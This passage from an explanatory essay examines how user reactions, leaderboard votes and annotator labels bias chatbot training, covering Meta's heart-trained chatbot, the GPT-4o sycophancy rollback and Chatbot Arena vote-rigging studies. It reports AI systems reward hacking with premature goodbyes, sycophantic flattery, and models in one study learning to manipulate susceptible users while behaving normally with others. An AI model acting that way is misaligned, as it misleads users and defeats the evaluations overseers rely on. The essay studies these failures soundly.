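Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The difference of 0.07 points at the lower weight implies that people would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time, and the difference of 0.25 points at the higher weight implies about 56%. These figures come from a reward model's predictions, and users in the live test did not rate helpfulness.

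The evidence for the smaller increase in hearts, 9.7%, is also weaker than it looks, because Meta randomised users but tested significance as if the million prompts per version were independent. A user who sends fifty hearts therefore counts as fifty separate pieces of evidence. Under this assumption the p-value is 0.034, so a result at least this large would occur about one time in thirty if the Love reward had no effect. If repeated hearts from the same people made the true variance 17% larger than the formula assumes, the increase would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% increase would still be significant if the variance were almost nine times as large.

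### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned to predict hearts for farewells, so the chatbot trained with it learned to say goodbye.

Sometimes the chatbot said goodbye too early. When one user greeted it partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and received a new goodbye each time. Both Love-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

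This is the same kind of confounding as with the forum members and their running jokes. A good conversation causes both the farewell and the heart, so the two appear together in the data, but adding a farewell to a bad conversation doesn't make it good.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the 28% increase. If messages with "bye" get twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% should produce only about 2% more hearts. Other farewells, such as "take care", probably contributed, but much of the increase must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. Whether the warmer tone counts as reward hacking is debatable, since a cheerful reply may be better for someone who wants to chat with a cheerful companion. The farewells are a clearer case, because nobody who says hello wants to be sent away.

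Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a response for being likely to get a Love reaction only when its helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye would then earn this reward only where the user expects one. They leave this for future work and consider the chatbot with the lower Love weight a reasonable compromise for now.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with feedback buttons. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

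OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the GPT-4o update more fully. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

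The published evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. OpenAI gave no results for a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons. There were also earlier warning signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A reward signal introduced in April can't have caused those conversations. Earlier feedback may have contributed, because OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs reactions as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

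Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and none of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

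The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured much the same thing. If people press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, a model trained to earn thumbs-up should also do well in a test that counts thumbs-up. Similarly, the correlation of 0.95 that Meta reported shows that the reward model can predict hearts, but not that hearts indicate good answers.

People who openly discussed ChatGPT's sycophancy were much less pleased with it than the A/B test had suggested. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of what users wrote about the behavior, only about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it. Some users complained that praise is meaningless from a chatbot that validates everything. But people who write about sycophancy have noticed it, while someone who presses thumbs-up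 under a flattering reply may not have.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and block a launch over a model's personality even if the A/B results were good. It called the thumbs data often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and did not promise to stop using it. OpenAI does not appear to have since published a more detailed account of how much the buttons count.

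Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy a problem for the whole industry.

Long-term satisfaction is a sensible aim but hard to measure. A developer could count how many people return after a week or a month. That would catch flattery that soon becomes annoying, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot also returns every day. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. The newspaper identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish what part any particular reward signal played, but they show why frequent use is a poor measure of whether the conversations did people any good.

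### Politeness and reciprocity towards computers

You will probably be kinder about a book if its author asks what you thought of it than if somebody else does. Reeves and Nass (1996) use this example to introduce their finding that people are polite to computers too. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports two studies in which participants completed a task with a computer and then evaluated it. Some gave their answers on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably. The first study had only 30 participants.

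People don't seem to realise they are doing this. In Marketplace's *Minding your p's and q's with your laptop* (2010), Nass said that his participants denied having any social relationship with a computer, yet treated computers as teammates and accepted flattery from them.

A thumbs button under a chatbot's reply is much like a questionnaire about a computer that people fill out on that same computer. Any boost that politeness gives to the ratings would mislead a reward model only if some replies got a larger boost than others.

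Reciprocity could have this effect. B. J. Fogg and Nass studied whether people return a computer's favours. In the version described in The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013), which credits the work to Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon, a computer first helped participants search for information. They were then asked to help the computer match a colour palette to human perception. They spent much longer on this if its search results had been useful. (Reciprocity between people who rate each other, such as buyers and sellers, is a separate matter, since a chatbot doesn't rate its users.)

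If people gave positive feedback only to repay useful help, this would not harm a reward model, because good answers would score higher. But people may also repay kindness. A heart for a reply that wishes the user a blessed day is perhaps closer to returning the good wishes than to grading the answer. Reeves and Nass also argued that people expect computers to be polite in return, and *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) quotes their warning that everyone will be disappointed if computers aren't. An accurate correction might therefore score lower because it is blunt.

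The old experiments may not apply directly to today's chatbots. They typically involved one session with a simple machine, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, whereas a modern chatbot can remember its user and adapt to them. This could make social responses stronger, though familiarity with computers might instead have weakened them. Even in the earlier research, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please or impress an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. None of these experiments measured thumb or heart reactions, so they offer a plausible reason why such reactions might be biased but no estimate of how large the bias is.

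### How much people prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that several commercial chatbots were sycophantic. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma's team also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. A year later, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. An A/B test that reported only averages could easily miss this manipulation.

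More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is real but depends heavily on the situation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from appropriate agreement, such as agreeing with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims, and whether those claims were true. The grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of a sample of 299 answers.

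In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points on the public voting site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to capture diverse values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these differences weak, which is fair for the datasets as a whole. But pairs that tie in agreeableness don't teach a reward model to favour either agreement or disagreement. Among the pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of about 0.36, nearly as large as the gap of 0.41 that the twenty friends produced. With strong optimisation, even this modest preference could make a chatbot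 habitually agreeable.

Much of the preference for validation may be deserved, though. In HH-RLHF, it was 14.5 points for true factual claims but only 3.4 points for mistaken claims about morality or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, it was 23.4 points for such mistaken claims, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. The preference clearly depends on who the annotators are and what they are asked to do. A chatbot's own users are probably more like Arena voters than like paid annotators, since they are judging replies to things they actually said.

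Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people react in live conversations to four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. About 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one version, and another 198 received feedback on their emails from one. When simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

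Participants nevertheless rated the objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot. People may dislike being corrected more than they enjoy extra flattery. Or the ordinary chatbot may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with the user 71.7% of the time in a test using opinions about natural language processing. Each study had only about fifty people per version, so it could also have missed small differences. The instructions for the objective chatbot changed its manner as well as its accuracy, so participants may have objected to the way it disagreed.

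*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, most often through sycophantic validation. In separate data on user feedback, conversations with the potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than the baseline. This is a correlation among people who chose to react, but a developer would use those reactions for training.

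Sycophancy also has sources other than human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before their question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. A small model trained on scores from an AI judge instead of human raters also became slightly more sycophantic when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy than when they played these values down. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a range of models and found no substantial increase in sycophancy over time.

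### What users know and models do not

Discarding user feedback would remove some of this bias, but it would also remove information that is hard to get elsewhere. Users know whether the code ran, whether the recipe worked and what they meant by their question.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured the value of this information. They planted errors, such as a reversed logical condition, in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. Two language models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback. Without feedback, the stronger model fixed 86.3% of the errors and the weaker one 42.7%. When the feedback explained how to fix the error, they fixed 95.6% and 77.9%.

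A thumbs-down contains no explanation, so another of their tests is more relevant to buttons. On a smaller sample, they told the models only that something was wrong. The stronger model fixed 3.4 percentage points more errors than without feedback, and the weaker one 10.3 points more. Even a complaint with no explanation is useful when it is justified. Every complaint in the experiment was justified, but a real user may press thumbs-down because the chatbot refused to agree with them. Some people also deliberately misuse the buttons to steer a model.

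For real conversations, the researchers extracted complaints and corrections that users had typed. They kept just under half of these, the ones that should apply to anyone asking the same question. This feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one. These results are less certain, because an AI judge decided whether a new answer addressed the complaint. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on the real conversations, although they had agreed well on the planted errors. A model that has read the complaint also has an obvious advantage, because the test is whether its answer addresses that complaint.

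AI judges were not a reliable replacement for users. In real conversations where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, a strong AI judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges were worst at recognising corrections the models could not have made by themselves. This is a good argument for keeping users' corrections but a weaker one for keeping hearts, which rarely come with a correction. The experiments also revised individual answers rather than training a model on the feedback.

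### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers could try to find and remove the biased judgements. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how a reward model's errors on a small, trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. A label that increases the errors is suspect. To look for sycophancy, they used a trusted set of 171 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and objective. The method found deliberately planted biased labels better than GPT-4o did. They also applied it to the original HH-RLHF data, where human annotators agreed that 47 of 100 flagged labels were wrong. Deleting everything the method flags would therefore remove about as many acceptable labels as bad ones. To use the method on heart reactions, a developer would first need trusted judgements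 from people whom the chatbot had not just complimented.

The alternative is to leave the data alone and subtract points for the unwanted feature, as Shapira and colleagues propose for agreement with false beliefs. Training may then exploit some other feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Because reward models often favour long answers, the researchers trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token (a word-like unit of text). The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiment with four random seeds, but used only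 one language model and one reward model.

A possible explanation is that expressions of doubt make answers longer. A model pushed to be brief can drop "I'm not certain, but", and the reward model may even score the answer higher without it because it sounds more confident.

Length and flattery are also connected. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. It takes longer to explain to someone why they were wrong. A penalty on length might therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

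Meta's chatbot may be another example. Han and colleagues made sure that the Love reward model had little preference for long replies, and reply length stayed nearly constant while cheerfulness and goodbyes increased. They didn't train a version with a stronger preference for length, so nobody knows whether controlling length made the farewells worse. If Meta penalised the word "bye", the chatbot might switch to "take care". A penalty on all farewells could push it towards compliments, and counting goodbyes wouldn't reveal that change.

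Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers does not solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training leads the chatbot to write new kinds of answers, which the fixed set may not contain. For example, if the set contains no premature goodbyes, the test can't show that the reward model gives them high scores.

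The researchers therefore recommend optimising a chatbot against the corrected reward, then checking the new answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of this information to show that the correction had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another. Such checks take a lot of resources, and they cover only the faults that someone has decided to measure. OpenAI's testers, for example, noticed that something was off about GPT-4o but had no measure for it.

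## Public voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public compare answers from AI models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a ranking, which developers use to market their models. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

Chatbot Arena voters see two answers to the same message and don't know which models wrote them, whereas someone who reacts to a chatbot's reply elsewhere usually sees one answer and knows which product wrote it. Arena's setup removes several social influences on the vote. But a high rank is worth a great deal to a developer, so there is more reason to game the votes.

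### How the site works

A visitor types a question or task, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and only then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena uses those votes only for research.

The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so a chatbot's score depends on the strength of its opponents as well as on how often it wins. Two chatbots that have never been matched directly can still be compared through opponents they share. Arena scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, and a 10-point lead gives 51%. The twenty friends' 60-to-40 vote would be a lead of about 70 points.

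### What hiding the names leaves in place

Chatbot Arena doesn't show voters earlier votes, so they can't copy them the way forum readers do. There is no human author to support or return a favour to. A voter who admires a company can't favour its model without first recognising it.

Flattery still works. As the section on reaction buttons described, Arena voters tend to prefer the more agreeable of two answers.

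Voters are also self-selected, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's users are disproportionately software developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. These voters may be honest, but their votes provide little evidence of how well a model explains medieval poetry.

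Style also affects the ranking, which changed when LMArena adjusted scores for answer length and formatting. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames voters for choosing answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. The 52% is not an error rate, because Surge AI's own judgement was the only standard, and the company has a commercial interest in making free public votes look bad.

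Finally, a voter may recognise a model by its style, or simply ask it who made it. Arena discards votes if an answer reveals the model's name, and it strengthened this check in July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The check can't catch a voter who recognises a favourite model by its phrasing. It is unknown how many votes come from this kind of loyalty. Arena could roughly estimate the number by comparing votes on the same pairs of models with and without names, although people who choose to compare two named models may differ from other visitors.

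### How the votes reach training

Arena trains a reward model on its users' votes. Its AutoEval system, which went live on 30 July 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, uses this model to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. According to Arena, the system takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model, trained on millions of votes, scores both answers, and the difference in scores is converted into a fractional vote. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

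To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. This ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking based on human votes. As with Meta's Love model, this shows only that the reward model predicts the votes, including any biases in them. AutoEval ranks models and does not train them, but Arena suggests that developers use it to pick the most promising of many candidates, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models.

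Developers also receive data from the site. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, offered up to 20% of the votes to developers who tested an unreleased model. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations with these developers to help them improve their models. The original research paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), promised a public dataset of more than 100,000 votes.

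The votes have also been used to evaluate other reward models. For LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the site's operators trained nine versions of a small Llama model, each with a different reward model choosing the preferred answers. They then put them on the site and used 12,190 votes to determine which reward model had given the best result. A reward model that favors formatting as the voters do would have an advantage in this test.

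Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the versions beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The improvement didn't carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

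Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the ArenaHard contests. That does limit the result, and the experiment also didn't train a reward model on votes. The experiment still suggests that Arena's prompts are distinctive enough for a developer to prepare for them. Prompts can also repeat word for word, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 did in January 2025. There is little public information about which commercial chatbots have been trained on Arena votes.

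Rigged votes could do more harm in training than the votes of friends on a forum, whose bias a reward model can learn only indirectly. Someone who rigs votes for an unnamed model has to recognise it from its text. The habits that identify the model then recur in winning answers, where a reward model can easily learn to value them. This is a prediction from how reward models work, and none of the vote-rigging studies described below trained a reward model on rigged votes.

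### Why votes on other models matter

A vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose model R ranks just above model T. R's score is based on its contests with model C, which it wins three times out of four, so R's score is fixed at 191 points above C's. T has never been compared with C. If C then loses several contests against a fourth model and its score drops by 30 points, R's score also drops by 30 points, and T moves ahead of R.

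In the real ranking, each model has been compared with many others, so a single vote has a tiny effect. But that effect spreads through the whole network of comparisons to the scores of other models.

This makes rigging more efficient. With more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appears in only about 1% of contests, so a rigger who waits for a favourite model wastes almost all of their time. An earlier paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), considered only this kind of rigging. It estimated that moving a low-ranked model up one place would take more than 10,000 contests, and a high-ranked one more than 20,000.

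Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated a rigger who tries to raise one target model by voting in every contest, including those without that model. They worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid distorting the real ranking. They had warned the operators in September 2024. In the easiest case, the rigger knew the name of every model and added 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the total. The target model rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the rigger acted only in contests that included it. It still gained five or six places when it appeared in none of the new contests. Adding 100,000 votes from other people reduced the gains by about one place. The researchers report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

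A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 votes, and the rigger had to guess the models' names with software trained to recognise their answers. The average gain was five places in the ranking when the rigger could see past votes and three when only the public scores were available. The software also recognised most of the answers in a small test with three models on the real site.

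Many of the targets were older, weaker models such as Vicuna-7B, and the typical starting position in the large simulation was around 92nd, where a ten-place rise would have little marketing value. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested all 55 models in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. With up to 10,000 added votes, the most successful model rose 20 places, and 23 models rose more than ten. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more contests. But many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes.

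The study also simulated ways to game the rankings without false votes. A developer's supporters could write all their prompts in a language that its model handles unusually well and then vote honestly. Someone could also enter copies of an unrelated model that the model they want to promote beats more reliably than its rivals do. Adding copies works because Bradley-Terry scores behave much like the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Ten added copies moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

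These numbers probably overstate the danger to the live ranking. Ten thousand votes are a tenth of the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, but a much smaller share of the millions that Arena has collected. These studies used simulated rigging to show that the ranking can be manipulated, and none identifies a case in which someone rigged votes on the live site.

A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even when all the votes are honest. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing only two of 57,477 votes changed the leader. The two models were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart, and the result mainly means that their scores were almost equal. Arena explains that it now publishes a range of plausible ranks alongside each model's position, which makes such near-ties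 easier to see.

### Defences against rigged votes

Min, Pang and colleagues tested three defences in their simulations. The simplest temporarily blocks an account that gives the same verdict in many contests in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from a rigger who abstained whenever the target model was absent, even when an account could give the same verdict 100 times in a row before being blocked. It would not stop a rigger whose votes vary.

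The second defence compares each account's votes with the normal voting pattern. It caught some kinds of rigging, but when the simulated rigger mixed in ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and the rigger kept most of the gain. The rigging method that relied only on public scores was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

The third defence discards surprising votes. In its strictest form, it ignored any vote in which a model with an expected win rate above 70% lost. The most effective riggers still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten. The filter also seriously distorts honest results. If one model is expected to beat another 75% of the time, the filter deletes the quarter of honest votes that go to the weaker one. This gives the stronger model a perfect record against the weaker one and exaggerates its lead.

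Measures that raise the cost of voting look more promising than measures that try to recognise dishonest votes. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators on such defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and a system for detecting malicious users. The team was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. They concluded that the measures made an attack substantially more costly, but this was an estimate, because attackers' actual costs are unknown. A login also does little to stop a company's employees from voting for its models from their own accounts.

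### Publishing the best of ten equal models

A developer can also raise a score without casting any votes. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1200. Each version gets 1,000 votes in a private test against models of about the same strength. With so few votes, chance typically moves a score up or down by about 11 points. The average of the ten scores will be close to 1200, but the highest will be about 1217. If the developer publishes only that version, its score will be about 17 points too high.

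The advantage grows slowly with the number of versions tested. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 22 points too high. The advantage shrinks as more votes come in. If the chosen version from the first example receives 2,000 further votes and its score counts all 3,000, the expected error falls to about 6 points. The advantage would disappear if the operators discarded the test votes and started the count again.

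In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a developer can exploit that noise by choosing the higher score.

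The size of the effect is a better reason for disagreement. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for its simulations of the gain from private testing, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that the spread of quality between the simulated versions was an arbitrary choice. Arena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation used for the ten equal models gives 14 points in that case, so Arena's number is reasonable for versions whose scores differ only by luck.

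Real versions usually differ in quality and style as well. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimise for people's preferences. But the test finds the version that Arena's voters like best, so if they overvalue long, well-formatted or flattering answers, repeated testing selects for those qualities. Collecting more votes will not remove that advantage.

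### What developers did

Developers tested many versions of their models in private. Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main site. Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly after its tests, had another 16 on the ranking for models that can process images. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

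Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the site. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

Arena also denied having an unstated policy, noting that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules allowed a developer to withdraw a model and receive its results privately. But they were apparently less clear about testing many versions at once, since Arena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions.

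Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the smaller company Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

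Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9%. The disagreement was mostly about labels, because the figure Arena criticised, just under 9%, covered only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change. For example, if a model is retired while most prompts are in English, its ranking won't reflect how well it answers later prompts in Russian.

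### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and promoted a model with a very high Arena score. That model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one Meta had made available for download. A later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a developer that tested 27 private versions before publishing one that ranked second.

In a statement on 8 April, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clear that its model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change their rules. In an example of the customised model's style from Surge AI, the model was asked what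 time it was and replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never answered the question.

This is the clearest documented case of gaming on the site. Meta optimised a model for preference judgements, and the public saw its score next to the name of a different model. There is no evidence that Meta rigged any votes. It is not known how many points came from the customisation and how many from choosing a favourable version among the 27.

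### Rules and oversight in 2026

Arena's current policy closes the gap that the Llama 4 episode exposed. A developer that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must now confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the released version differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it is retested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and adjusts its score calculation to account for some models appearing more often than others.

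Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the public release. This corrects for much of the luck in choosing the best-scoring of several equally good versions. But developers may still test multiple versions and see the results privately, and the policy sets no fixed limit on their number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for the permanent publication of every score, which would let anyone see how many versions a model had been chosen from.

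Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June and that it raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. When it announced the funding, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. The published audits do not show that payments have affected any rank, but selling to companies it ranks makes independent checks of Arena more important.

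Outsiders can check part of the system because Arena has published its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data, from which anyone can recalculate scores. Arena describes the shared data as including prompts, results and model names, but does not mention information about voters. Researchers would need to know which votes came from the same person to find a group of accounts that always helps the same model. Arena does not appear to publish how many votes its fraud detection rejects or how often it misses a planted attack.

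## Paid and volunteer annotators

Arena's voters come and go as they please, but paid annotators follow written instructions for a client who can reject their labels, and a reviewer often compares those labels with someone else's. Volunteers on an open project have no client, but they may have a public score to maintain. Both groups can have reasons to give the label others expect instead of the one they believe is correct.

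### Working to someone else's standard

Written guidelines deliberately replace part of the annotator's own taste. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, instructed people ranking replies to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore their personal beliefs. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one. An annotator who finds such admissions irritating should still follow the rule. The label then shows how well a reply fits the guidelines, which may be what the developer wants, but it isn't evidence of what the annotator likes. When the guidelines don't cover a case, a conscientious annotator may try to guess what their writer would have chosen.

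Annotators learn what a client wants from its reactions to their work. Lambert describes a typical preference contract as six weeks of deliveries, with the first weeks used for calibration. Clients usually discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. If a client keeps rejecting labels that favour blunt answers, annotators will probably stop choosing blunt answers, even if they like them.

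Reviewers add to the pressure on annotators to conform. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe checks by experts as the industry's main form of quality control, but argue that they suit preference data badly because two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers. For example, if 70% of annotators like the chattier of two answers and 30% like the plainer one, someone in the minority who reports honestly will match a random colleague 30% of the time, and could raise that to 70% by voting for the chattier answer. If the vendor drops everyone whose agreement falls below 60%, annotators in the minority must either leave or misreport their preferences, and the dataset will show more agreement than there was among the original annotators.

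Some annotators have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answers change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

These pressures are plausible, but none of these papers measures how often paid annotators suppress an honest preference. Liu and colleagues, for instance, model an annotator who carelessly picks at random rather than one who carefully guesses what the reviewer likes.

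### OpenAssistant: volunteers who rank one another

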